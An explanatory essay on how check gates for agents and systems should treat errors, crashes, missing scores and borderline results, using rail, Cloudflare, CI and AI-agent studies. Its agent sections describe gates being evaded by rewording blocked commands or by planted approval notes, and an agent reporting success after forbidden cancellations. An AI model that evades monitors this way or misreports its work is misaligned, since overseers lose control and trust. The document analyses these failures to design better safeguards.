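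A blocking-only condition would not have prevented the collision, because a false pass lets the action proceed under either rule. However, the accident does show that a required-to-pass design can contain a hidden failure.

It also casts doubt on how reliably people notice wrongful refusals. Nearly every train that crossed the section lost its speed commands when it should not have, yet the NTSB found no record of a driver reporting it. Drivers often lost speed commands when they were close to the train ahead, and the driver of the stopped train assumed this was why the train had lost them.

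Alarms at the control center were no more help. In a typical week, its computers raised about 5,000 alarms for track circuits that showed a train where there was none, and about 3,000 for circuits that failed to show one. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits caused most of these alarms. The transit authority had classed them as minor, and the software cleared them after 60 seconds if nobody responded. If all trace of a train vanished for 30 seconds, the software also deleted it from the display without raising an alarm. This removed more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week, but the software could not have distinguished them from a real train that the circuits had lost.

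The routine test also missed the fault. Within about a day of the repair, a maintenance crew ran the circuit's quarterly test by laying a wire across the rails near the transmitter to imitate a train. The circuit detected the wire and passed. After the accident, investigators repeated the test at several points and found that the circuit could not detect a wire in the middle of the section.

The authority had learned about this weakness four years earlier, when a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect stopped trains and two drivers had to brake to avoid collisions. One of them estimated that he had stopped about 20 feet short of the train ahead. The authority then issued a bulletin requiring technicians to test the middle of each circuit as well, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. Records later showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been intermittently failing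 to detect trains since at least 1988.

Using the quarterly test interval as T in the formula λT/2 would have made both circuits look safer than they were. If the test cannot reveal a certain fault, T for that fault is the time until somebody discovers it in another way, which at Rosslyn was at least 16 years.

Engineers had a way to find such faults without knowing their cause. After the Rosslyn incident, they wrote a program that searched past records for any section that became vacant less than three seconds after the train reached the next one. A four-car train cannot clear a section that fast, so the circuit must have stopped detecting it. They recommended running the program monthly, but an official found no documentation that anyone had. After the collision, the authority ran a modified version twice a day, and the NTSB urged it to analyze the data in real time. A software team can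 look for similarly impossible results, such as a test suite that reports success in two seconds when it normally takes ten minutes.

Software checks can also get stuck on "pass" when the gate reuses an old result. Saltzer and Schroeder advise skepticism toward proposals to save time by storing the result of an authority check, because the user's authority may have changed since. If a gate stores a result on Monday that a branch is safe to delete, and a colleague adds work to the branch on Tuesday, the gate would still allow the deletion on Wednesday.

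### Agent gates that admit the call when they crash

Some designers let the action proceed when a check breaks. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on an AI customer-service agent in a simulated airline booking system. The system carries out any correctly formatted request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids, so an agent that cancels a booking against the rules gets no error message and may report success. In 78% of the failures with GPT-4o mini, an older and inexpensive model, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error.

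Each gate is a short program that reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows or rejects the call. It does not use a language model, so the same inputs always give the same result. The main experiment used four gates, for cancellations, baggage, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent had not yet read. When a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. When a gate crashes, the surrounding program records the error and lets the call through. Reddy and colleagues chose this blocking-only behavior so that bugs in the gates would not cause new false blocks.

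They ran 50 tasks five times each, with and without the gates, and counted a run as successful if the database ended in the correct state. The gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 21 percentage points for the gain. The share of tasks on which the agent succeeded all five times rose from 8% to 26%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain in success rate, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

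Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, as expected if the gates caused it. In a smaller trial with GPT-5.2, a stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat the trial and consider the result only suggestive.

The researchers also compared each rejected call with a reference solution to the task. They counted a rejection as a false block if the reference solution made the same change. This audit included a fifth gate, for basic economy fares, that was not part of the main experiment.

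| Gate | Rejections | Correct | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Passenger number | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Letting calls through after a crash prevented none of these 63 false blocks, because each came from a gate that ran normally and returned the wrong verdict. The same was true in a second simulation, of a retail business whose tools already enforced most of the rules. Success there fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had feared that bugs in gates would cause false blocks, and they attribute most of the drop to a bug that made a gate reject corrected requests without crashing.

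Reddy and colleagues do not report how often a gate crashed, so their results cannot show whether admitting the call after a crash was the better choice. The harm would depend on which gate crashed and when. The cancellation gate produced almost all of the improvement. If it crashed whenever a booking had no insurance information, every forbidden cancellation of such a booking would go through. The agent would again see no error, which is the failure the gates were built to prevent, and people would learn of the crash only by reading the error log.

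The gates could instead treat a crash as a rejection and return a message that the call could not be verified. That might do little harm if the agent found another way to finish, but agents do not always recover from a rejection. In one task the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five times. If a crash blocked the only correct action, the task would fail even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

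The study also found a benefit in only one simulated business. The researchers wrote the gates from the same policy they tested them on, held back no tasks, and did not test whether a firmer prompt would have worked as well. These limits don't affect the guarantee that a working gate stops the calls its rule forbids, but that guarantee no longer holds when the gate crashes.

### A missing score that counted as a bot

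On November 18, 2025, a fault in one of Cloudflare's checks stopped ordinary visitors from reaching websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites, and the check scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. The company called the outage its worst since 2019.

The scoring model relies on a file that lists the traits it should consider, and Cloudflare sends a new version to its whole network every few minutes. A change to database permissions caused the file to contain duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the faulty version exceeded the software's limit of 200, and the scoring module failed.

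Cloudflare was moving customers between two versions of its proxy, the software that passes requests to their websites, and the error affected each version differently. The new version crashed, so visitors whose requests depended on the module saw an error page. The old version kept passing requests but gave every one a bot score of 0. Customers whose rules blocked bots therefore blocked large numbers of real people, while customers whose rules did not use the scores saw no effect.

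Cloudflare's *Bot scores* defines a scale from 1, almost certainly automated, to 99, almost certainly human, and lists 0 as "not computed". Because 0 is below 30, the rule "block if the score is below 30" would stop every request that has no score, as a required-to-pass condition would, even though it looks blocking-only. To make the rule blocking-only, so that it stops a request only on evidence that it came from a bot, a customer would have to write "block if the score is from 1 to 29".

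Which error occurred depended on the direction of the scale. On the branch gate's scale, where 0 means no danger, the same default would have let every deletion through. A separate "no score" value that the software cannot accidentally compare with a number would force whoever writes the rule to decide what should happen when a score is missing.

Other Cloudflare services varied in how they handled missing information. Its email security service temporarily lost access to a source of data on senders' reputations. It kept delivering mail but detected spam less accurately, as a blocking-only gate would. Its login service for customers' internal applications turned most users away, and nobody whose login failed reached the application. People already logged in were unaffected because the service did not check them again.

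The outage supports Saltzer and Schroeder's claim that people quickly notice wrongful refusals. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31. By contrast, the faulty track circuit in Washington had gone five days without anyone recognizing the danger. Finding the cause of the outage took much longer than noticing the symptoms. The system sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, so for a time the network alternated between working and failing. The team at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was not flowing normally until 14:30.

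Cloudflare's planned fixes included reviewing how every module in the proxy handles errors and checking its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users. The stricter checks could stop a faulty file before it reached the scoring module.

### Skipped checks

Software teams also have to decide what a gate should do when a test produces no result. As described earlier, GitHub counts a skipped job as a success, even for a required check, so a skip doesn't block the merge. After a timeout, however, GitHub says that someone must usually review the details before the change can merge.

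The difference makes sense because teams often skip a test on purpose when it has no bearing on the change. If a programmer corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions, there is nothing for the database tests to check, and a gate that waited for them would block the change forever. But a job can also be skipped by mistake. If someone writes the skipping rule too broadly, a change to the database code might merge without its tests, and the required check would still show success.

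CircleCI's treatment of skipped jobs, in which no test runs, shows how difficult the choice is. CircleCI had been reporting these jobs as failures when its *Paused* announced that the service would report them as successes to match GitHub. CircleCI postponed the change after feedback from users and later dropped it. When it announced that decision, it was reporting skipped jobs as "pending", which is neither a pass nor a fail.

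A team can avoid relying on either company's default by adding a final job that always runs and making that job the required check. The job would pass only if each test succeeded or the team had listed a valid reason for skipping it. Someone could still get around the gate, because GitHub lets any person or program with permission to change a project's code set the status of any check. They could mark the final job as successful without running it.

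## Scores near the threshold

A check can run properly and still not settle whether a condition is met, because the score is too close to the limit. Suppose a warehouse may ship a food product only if its temperature is 4 °C or less, and a gate reads the temperature from a thermometer that is as likely to read high as low. When the thermometer shows exactly 4.0 °C, the true temperature is equally likely to be above or below the limit, so the gate will be wrong half the time whether it ships the product or holds it.

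The chance of a mistake falls as the reading moves away from the limit. An instrument's standard uncertainty, u, describes the spread of its errors. If the errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, about two-thirds of readings fall within u of the true value and about 95% within 2u. In the table, u is 0.5 °C and the gate ships at any reading up to 4.0 °C.

| Reading | Chance that the product is too warm | Gate's decision | Chance that the decision is wrong |
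|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 °C | 2.3% | Ships | 2.3% |
| 3.5 °C | 16% | Ships | 16% |
| 4.0 °C | 50% | Ships | 50% |
| 4.5 °C | 84% | Holds | 16% |
| 5.0 °C | 97.7% | Holds | 2.3% |

OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), also known as JCGM 106, calls this rule "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", because the producer and the customer share the consequences of wrong decisions. The rule works well if few items come near the limit, and it works better with a cap on the measurement uncertainty. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from the British laboratory accreditor UKAS, gives the example of a vehicle that passes if it weighs less than 2,200 kg on a scale whose 95% uncertainty is at most 100 kg. The cap narrows the range of readings where mistakes are likely, though the risk at the limit is still 50%.

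### Guard bands

A designer can make one of the two errors rarer by moving the cut-off away from the limit. OIML calls the gap a guard band. If T is an upper limit and w is the width of the guard band, there are two ways to use it:

- Guarded acceptance: accept only if the reading is at most T − w.
- Guarded rejection: reject only if the reading is above T + w.

A common choice is w = 2u, which is 1 °C for the warehouse thermometer. Under guarded acceptance, the warehouse then ships the product only at readings up to 3 °C, so it rarely ships anything too warm but holds back more good product. Under guarded rejection, it holds the product only at readings above 5 °C, so it holds back little good product but ships more that is too warm.

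Guarded acceptance is a required-to-pass condition because the product ships only if the reading is clearly inside the limit, while guarded rejection is blocking-only because the product ships unless the reading is clearly outside it.

ISO 14253-1, an international standard for inspecting manufactured parts, used to set the guard band w to 2u by default. Under that rule, according to OIML, an accepted part has at most a 2.3% chance of being out of specification. The chance is that high only if the reading falls exactly on the cut-off. The 2017 edition, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), sets the maximum at 5%, which usually means a guard band of 1.65u. The committee changed the rule partly because the 2u band raised production costs unnecessarily.

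The standard uses the term "uncertainty zone" for readings so close to the limit, on either side, that nobody can prove whether the part meets the specification. A part in that zone counts as rejected if someone is trying to prove that it meets the specification, and as accepted if someone is trying to prove that it doesn't. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the manufacturer has to prove that a part is good and the customer has to prove that it is bad. A reseller has to do both, so it can end up with a part that it can neither return nor sell. The standard suggests that the reseller show its customer the manufacturer's own measurements.

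### A speeding ticket

OIML works through guarded rejection with a police radar on a road where the limit is 100 km/h. The radar's standard uncertainty is 2% of the reading, and the police want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. On the normal curve, that means the reading must exceed the limit by at least 3.09u. For a reading v:

v − 3.09 × 0.02v ≥ 100

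v ≥ 100 / (1 − 0.0618) ≈ 106.6

The guide rounds this to 107 km/h. The same arithmetic in the other direction gives the reading that would prove a driver had kept to the limit:

v + 3.09 × 0.02v ≤ 100

v ≤ 100 / (1 + 0.0618) ≈ 94.2

Suppose the police stop an ordinary car only when there is proof that it was speeding, but let a truck carrying explosives continue only when there is proof that it stayed within the speed limit.

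| Reading (km/h) | Car (blocking-only) | Explosives truck (required-to-pass) |
|---|---|---|
| 94 or less | Continues | Continues |
| 95 to 106 | Continues | Stops |
| 107 or more | Stops | Stops |

The two designs give different results only for readings from 95 to 106 km/h. That band is wide because 99.9% is a demanding standard. At a reading of 105 km/h, there is about a 99% chance that the driver was speeding, but a car would still be allowed to continue. A radar with an uncertainty of 1% would narrow the band to 97–103 km/h, so more speeding cars would get tickets and fewer trucks would be stopped wrongly.

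The calculation assumes that the police know nothing about traffic speeds before they take a reading. If every driver were doing 99 km/h, radar error would still push about 6 readings in 100,000 over the 106.6 cut-off, and all of those tickets would be wrong. The base rate therefore matters too, even with a guard band.

### Danger scores are harder to measure

The branch check described earlier returned "undecided" for danger scores between 0.3 and 0.8. Guard bands of 2u would give those cut-offs if the limit were 0.55 and the standard uncertainty, u, were 0.125. Because the true danger of deleting a branch is unknown, designers can't measure the check's errors the way a laboratory tests a radar against a known speed. They have to estimate the errors from examples that people have labeled acceptable or unacceptable.

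Some scores also leave little room for a guard band. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a content-screening model that reasons before giving a verdict. The model scored 99.8% of cases at 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those values changed almost nothing. With false positives capped at 1%, the model kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches. A model that gave a label without reasoning had much more usable scores.

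Even well-spread scores can overlap too much between actions that should be blocked and actions that should be allowed. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested scores meant to help spot unauthorized actions by AI agents. With a cut-off that flagged none of the authorized actions tested, the scores caught only 12 of 48 unauthorized actions using one model and 18 using another. A blocking-only gate with that cut-off would have had no false blocks in the test but would have missed most of the unauthorized actions.

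### What to do with an undecided action

A gate can require a retest when a score falls near the threshold. UKAS describes a pressure test with a limit of 120 kPa in which a reading up to 120 passes, a reading above 130 fails, and anything in between means "Retest".

Retesting helps if the errors are random. The average of four independent radar readings has half the uncertainty of one, so it would narrow the undecided band by about half. Averaging would not help if the radar always read 5% high. Similarly, a language model that has misunderstood a request to "clean up old branches" may misunderstand it again given the same evidence. The gate would do better to check whether the team has already merged the branches, or to ask the user.

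A slower, more accurate check can also decide cases near the threshold. OIML gives the example of a laboratory that screens farm animals for nandrolone, a banned steroid that some animals produce naturally. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per liter, and the laboratory adds a guard band of 0.37 so that it is at least 95% sure a flagged sample exceeds the limit. A reading of 2.37 or more still only makes the sample suspect, and a confirmation test follows. Some coding agents similarly back up a fast classifier with a slower one.

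Other agent gates bring in a person. In *NEXUS* (2026), when an agent's plan breaks exactly one critical rule, a risk score determines whether the gate blocks the plan or asks the user to confirm it. This raised the system's share of correct responses by 27 percentage points. The gate in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) gives the agent feedback and a limited number of retries. If the retries run out, the gate permanently blocks the call and sends the full history to a person.

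A gate that asks a person about a borderline score still needs one of the two conditions, because the person may not reply. If the user has gone home, the gate's designer must already have decided whether the deletion waits or goes ahead.

There is also the question of when a second opinion is worth its cost. C. K. Chow answered it in 1970 with a rule that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates. In this literature, "rejection" means declining to decide, not blocking the action. Let p be the probability that an action is unacceptable, and let c be the cost of asking someone, as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision:

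- Block if p is above 1 − c.
- Allow if p is below c.
- Ask if p is between c and 1 − c.

Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1 and asking has a loss of 0.2. The gate should then ask whenever p, the probability that the action should be blocked, is between 0.2 and 0.8. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 for allowing the action, 0.7 for blocking it, and 0.2 for asking. If asking has a loss of 0.5 or more, it is never worthwhile, because the better choice between allowing and blocking is wrong at most half the time.

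The rule assumes that the person always answers correctly and that a false block is as harmful as a miss, which is often untrue at a safety gate. But it does not need an exact probability. If c is 0.2, a check that can determine whether p is above 0.8 does not have to distinguish 0.88 from 0.96.

### Repeating a check

Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on weapons testing during the Second World War, devised a rule for when to stop collecting evidence. The designer first chooses a target false block rate, α, and a target miss rate, β. After each run of the check, the gate calculates how many times likelier the results so far would be if the action were unacceptable than if it were acceptable. This number is the likelihood ratio:

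- Block if the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α.
- Allow if the ratio is at most β/(1 − α).
- Otherwise, run the check again.

The branch check from the first section fails 80% of unacceptable deletions and 2% of acceptable ones. With both targets set at 5%, the gate blocks at a ratio of 19 and allows at 1/19, or about 0.053. A fail multiplies the ratio by 0.80/0.02 = 40, so a fail on the first run blocks the deletion. A pass multiplies it by 0.20/0.98, or about 0.2, which isn't enough to allow the deletion. If the first two runs both pass, the ratio falls to about 0.04 and the gate allows the deletion. If the runs are independent, the miss rate falls from 20% to about 4%, while the false block rate stays near 2%.

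Repeating the check until it passes makes an unacceptable action more likely to get through. Software teams often do this with an unreliable test, assuming the failure was a fluke. If an unacceptable action has probability β of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − β)^k.

| Tries allowed | Miss rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
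| 2 | 36% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 49% | Under 0.001% |
| 5 | 67% | Practically zero |

With five tries, two-thirds of the bad deletions get through, even though nobody has changed the check or its threshold. Wald's rule avoids this because it counts the failures as well as the passes.

An agent can have the same effect without anyone intending it, because rewording a blocked command gives the check another chance to make a mistake. A check that always gives the same answer to the same command doesn't protect against rewording. The retry limit in *GuardianAgentBench* at least caps the number of attempts.

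### A gate that escalates borderline cases

*SFGA* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for companies deciding whether to buy a dataset for training language models. The gate uses statistics that take little computation to estimate the dataset's diversity, usefulness and repetitiveness, each with a 95% confidence interval.

An estimate is "decisive" if it rests on at least 20 observations and its interval is no wider than 0.25. It is "borderline" if the interval includes the threshold or the estimate is within 0.05 of it. The usefulness threshold is 0.55, so an estimate of 0.58 is borderline no matter how narrow its interval is. The gate relies on the statistics alone only if at least two of the three estimates are decisive, none is borderline, and the decisive ones agree.

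All other cases go to a debate between language models. One argues for buying the dataset, another argues against, and a third gives the verdict. The researchers tested the gate on 12 artificial datasets, five times each, and compared it with other ways of choosing between the statistics and the debate.

| Method | Correct decisions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics only | 75% | $0.004 |
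| Random choice, same budget as the gate | 82% | $0.017 |
| Debate every time | 83% | $0.020 |
| The gate | 90% | $0.017 |
| Best choice, made with the right answer known | 98% | $0.011 |

The gate was more accurate than debating every case and used slightly fewer resources. But it decided only 10 of the 60 cases from the statistics alone and sent the other 50 to debate. Both methods debated those 50, so most of the gate's advantage of four correct decisions presumably came from the other 10, which is a small basis for a general conclusion. Half the test cases were also easy, because their low diversity meant that the right answer was always to reject them. The gate got all of those right and 80% of the rest.

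The debates used to settle cases in the undecided band were unreliable. When Tian and colleagues swapped the order in which the two sides spoke, the verdict changed in 52% of cases. The side arguing against buying also won 80% of the time. This unreliability makes the undecided band less useful.

### Canary releases

Software teams sometimes give a new version of a program to a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. The *Canary Overview* in the documentation for Spinnaker, an open-source release tool, calls this a canary. Spinnaker compares the new version's error rates, response times and other measurements with those of the current version, and calculates a score from 0 to 100.

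According to Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the whole canary fails immediately if any run scores below the "marginal" threshold, and the final run must reach the "pass" threshold. The guide suggests starting with a marginal threshold of 75 and a pass threshold of 95, with one run per hour for three hours.

Suppose a team tracks 20 measurements in a single group. The score is the percentage that the tool has not flagged as significantly different.

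| Measurements flagged | Score | After hour 1 or 2 | After hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 95 or 100 | Continues | Passes |
| 2 to 5 | 75 to 90 | Continues | Fails |
| 6 or more | 70 or less | Fails | Fails |

The early runs apply a blocking-only condition to continuing the trial, and the final run applies a required-to-pass condition to the full release. This makes sense because a score of 80 after an hour might improve with more data, and continuing exposes only a few users to any harm. After the third hour there is no more data to wait for, and a mistake would reach everyone.

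How much the early runs matter also depends on whether the analysis is set to "growing" or "sliding." Spinnaker's *Add a canary stage to a pipeline* explains that each run of a growing analysis covers all the data since the start. A sliding analysis can be set so that each run covers only the latest hour. In that case, a version that scored 80 for two hours and 96 in the third would pass, even if its problems return every morning.

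The final threshold of 95 is also less strict than it looks, because each measurement counts in the release's favor unless there is clear evidence against it. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, the tool flags a measurement only if it finds a real difference with 98% confidence. In one of its examples, the new version responds 23% more slowly, exceeding the 20% the team allowed, but the measurement passes because the data are noisy. Noisy or scarce data therefore make passing easier, and Spinnaker recommends at least 50 data points per measurement.

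### Setting a threshold from known violations

A designer can set a threshold for a danger score without knowing its uncertainty. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes a method for gates that block an agent's action if its score is at or above the threshold. The designer chooses the highest acceptable miss rate, δ, and collects n actions that people have labeled as violations. The steps are:

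1. Run the check on all n violations and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
2. Calculate k = (n + 1) × δ, rounded down.
3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold. If k is 0, block everything.

With 99 violations and a target of 5%, k is 5. If the fifth-lowest score is 0.42, the gate blocks every action that scores 0.42 or more.

If the next violation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if it ranks among the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%. This limit holds even if the scores don't follow a normal curve or the check is poor.

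A bad check produces more false blocks. Ray tested language models of different sizes as checks on 60 example actions, with a target miss rate of 10%. The smallest model's scores were close to random, and the method made it block everything. A larger model blocked 58% of acceptable actions, and an even larger one blocked 3%.

The method also blocks everything if δ is less than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of labeled violations. With 18 violations, a new one has a 1 in 19 (5.3%) chance of scoring lower than all of them, so even a threshold at the lowest score seen so far could not guarantee 5%. A target of 5% needs at least 19 labeled violations, 1% needs 99, and 0.1% needs 999.

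This happened in Ray's main test, which had 35 violations and used half of them at a time to set the threshold. At a 5% target, all 23 models blocked everything. At 10%, k was 1 because there were only 17 or 18 examples, so the least suspicious violation alone set the threshold. Gemma-2-9B then missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable requests.

Longer tasks need even more examples. If a task involves 20 actions and the designer wants at most a 5% chance of any miss, the basic method allows only 0.25% per action, which requires 399 example violations. The designer can avoid this by using whole tasks as the examples, provided they resemble the tasks the agent will later carry out.

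The guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of examples the designer might have collected. A team that happened to collect unusually blatant violations would set its threshold too high and might not find out. The guarantee also does not limit false blocks. *Conf-Guard* (2026), which uses a similar method to end conversations in which a user tries to get around a model's safety rules, acknowledges that ending every conversation before it starts would also satisfy its guarantee.

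In its phishing experiments, *ConformalGuard* (2026) reverses Ray's method by setting thresholds from legitimate cases. This limits the share of legitimate cases the gate stops, but not the share of harmful cases it misses. It therefore suits a blocking-only condition, while Ray's method suits a required-to-pass condition, where the main concern is letting something harmful through.

Both methods depend on new cases resembling the examples. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), researchers set a threshold that flagged at most 3 of 192 legitimate replies from AI agents (under 2%). On new legitimate replies, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 (8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (36%) from another.

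An attacker can cause a similar shift on purpose. Ray added a short note to each violation claiming that an administrator had already approved it. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models. A guarantee based on violations without such notes would not cover violations with them.

In the same study, a malformed reply or a refusal from the model received a score of 0.5. As with Cloudflare's missing bot scores, the result then depends on the threshold. Either response blocks the action at a threshold of 0.4 and lets it through at 0.6.

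Blocking an action can change what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks containing planted attacks, with and without a gate. With a strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With a more lenient gate, 29 succeeded only when it was off and 22 only when it was on, so it was not clear that the lenient gate helped. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate on to agents that took a different path after a block. A threshold based on what an agent does without a gate does not reflect those paths.

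## Finding no harm and showing that there is none

Suppose a team wants to let its coding agent delete branches unsupervised, but only if it deletes a wrong branch in less than 1% of tasks. The agent completes 50 test tasks without a mistake. The team has found no harm, but it has not shown that the error rate is below 1%. An agent that deletes a wrong branch in 2% of tasks would still have a 36% chance of making no mistakes in 50 tasks.

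A blocking-only gate would let the agent start work, because no evidence counts against it. A required-to-pass gate would hold the agent back until the team had run more tests. The evidence is inconclusive, as it is for a reading inside a guard band, but here because there is too little of it.

### Opposite null hypotheses

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps unless the data are strong enough to reject it. Under a blocking-only condition, the null hypothesis is that the agent is harmless, so somebody has to show harm to stop it. A required-to-pass condition makes harm the null hypothesis, so the agent can't start until somebody shows that it is harmless.

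| | Blocking-only | Required-to-pass |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The error rate is 1% or less | The error rate is 1% or more |
| Data that would reject it | Clear evidence of a rate above 1% | Clear evidence of a rate below 1% |
| If the data cannot reject it | The agent starts work | The agent waits |
| False positive | False block | Miss |
| False negative | Miss | False block |

A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. It is a false block under a blocking-only condition and a miss under a required-to-pass one. Two teams could therefore both report a false positive rate of 5% when one wrongly blocks 5% of good agents and the other wrongly admits 5% of bad ones.

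The swap matters because researchers usually treat the two errors unequally. By convention, they allow a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20%, which gives the test 80% power, the chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis. At these rates, a blocking-only gate wrongly stops up to 5% of harmless agents but misses 20% of those that do as much harm as the test was designed to detect. A required-to-pass gate misses up to 5% of harmful agents but wrongly stops 20% of those that are as safe as its designers planned for. A team that copies the usual rates has therefore chosen which error to limit more tightly, perhaps without noticing.

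### How many clean trials are enough

If the agent's true error rate is p and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it completes n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 2% and 50 trials, that is 0.98^50, or 36%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team needs so many clean trials that an agent at exactly 1% would complete them at most 5% of the time:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05

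n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The team therefore needs 299 clean trials. With n clean trials, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n, so 50 clean trials only establish that the rate is below about 6%. The 95% means that an agent over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. If most submitted agents were over the limit, more than 5% of those that passed could be too, for the same reason that a low base rate makes most of a gate's blocks mistaken.

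This standard also stops many good agents. An agent with an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, gets through 299 trials without a mistake only 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% only 22% of the time. The team can reduce these false blocks by running 473 trials and allowing one mistake, which gives the same 95% confidence. The 0.1% agent then passes 92% of the time. But the team has to choose its plan before it starts. If it runs 299 trials, sees one mistake and only then decides to continue to 473, an agent with an error rate of exactly 1% has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

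The blocking-only gate in the example of 50 clean trials could stop the agent after a single mistake. But one mistake in 50 is weak evidence that the agent's error rate is above 1%, because an agent with a rate of exactly 1% makes at least one mistake in 50 trials 39% of the time. A gate that requires 95% confidence would block only after three mistakes in 50 trials. The table applies the 95% standard to both gates.

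| Trials | Blocking-only gate stops at | Chance that it admits a 2% agent | Required-to-pass gate allows | Chance that it admits a 0.1% agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 100% | Nothing | 0% |
| 50 | 3 mistakes | 92% | Nothing | 0% |
| 299 | 7 mistakes | 61% | 0 mistakes | 74% |
| 1,000 | 16 mistakes | 15% | Up to 4 mistakes | Over 99% |

Both gates make better decisions with more data. With less data, a blocking-only gate is easier to pass and errs towards passing, while a required-to-pass gate is harder to pass and errs towards blocking. Spinnaker's canary analysis has the blocking-only gate's weakness of being easier to pass when data are scarce.

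The calculations are also valid only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. If all 299 came from tidy projects with clearly named branches, they would provide little evidence of how the agent behaves in a project where two people use similar branch names.

### Spotify's decision rule

The music-streaming company Spotify uses both kinds of condition in a single gate. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the company's rule for deciding whether to release a product change. The rule uses results from an A/B test, in which the company randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares the two groups on a set of measurements, or metrics.

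| Type of metric | Condition for releasing the change | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one has clearly improved | Required-to-pass |
| Guardrail | Every one is clearly no worse than a set margin | Required-to-pass |
| Deterioration | None has clearly got worse | Blocking-only |
| Quality | No clear sign that the experiment itself is faulty | Blocking-only |

In one of Spotify's examples, a change is meant to increase the time people spend listening to music. Podcast listening is a guardrail metric, in case the extra music replaces some of it. The share of users whose app crashes is a deterioration metric. The quality check tests whether the two groups have the expected sizes, since a mismatch suggests something went wrong in assigning users. Spotify also tests every success and guardrail metric for deterioration.

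The guardrail test is a non-inferiority test. Its null hypothesis is that the change has made the metric worse by at least the margin, and the data have to reject that. The deterioration test's null hypothesis is that the metric is no worse at all. Suppose the margin for podcast listening is 1%. The table shows four invented results, each with a plausible range for the true change.

| Estimated change | Plausible range | Guardrail test | Deterioration test |
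|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2% | −0.7% to +0.3% | Passes | Finds no decline |
| −0.2% | −2.2% to +1.8% | Does not pass | Finds no decline |
| −0.5% | −0.8% to −0.2% | Passes | Finds a decline |
| −1.5% | −1.9% to −1.1% | Does not pass | Finds a decline |

The first two experiments produced the same estimate, but the second had fewer users. Both changes would pass the deterioration test, but the second fails the guardrail test because podcast listening might have fallen by 2%. The third row shows a real decline that is smaller than the margin, and Spotify's rule stops that change too. Schultzberg and colleagues see the double test as protection against teams that set their margins too wide.

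A deterioration test with little data can often miss real harm. Suppose a change raises the share of users with a crash from 1% to 1.2%. A test at the usual 5% level would detect the increase about 11% of the time with 1,000 users in each group, and more than 99% of the time with 100,000.

### Correcting for many metrics

When an experiment includes many tests, statisticians usually make each one stricter, because more tests mean more chances of a fluke. Schultzberg and colleagues show that the right correction depends on how the gate combines the results.

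A change needs to improve only one success metric. With five independent metrics, each tested at a 5% false positive rate, a change that has no effect has a 23% chance of appearing to improve at least one (1 − 0.95^5). Spotify therefore divides the 5% by the number of success metrics, which gives 1% for each of the five.

Every guardrail test has to pass before a change is released. If a change reduces podcast listening by more than the margin, it can be released only if the podcast test wrongly passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding other guardrails can't make its release more likely, so the guardrail tests' significance level, the 5% limit on false positives, needs no correction for the number of tests.

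The extra guardrails do create more chances of a false block. If each has 80% power, a harmless change passes one guardrail 80% of the time, but it passes all of ten independent ones only 0.8^10, or 11%, of the time. To prevent this, Spotify divides the allowed false negative rate by the number of guardrails plus one, with the extra one for the success metrics. With five guardrails and an overall limit of 20%, each test may wrongly fail only 3.3% of the time, so it needs about 97% power. That takes nearly twice as many users as 80% power, according to the standard sample-size formula.

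The rule also allows for false alarms from the deterioration and quality tests. If the combined false alarm rate of these tests were as high as the overall limit on false negatives, the correction would fail however many users there were.

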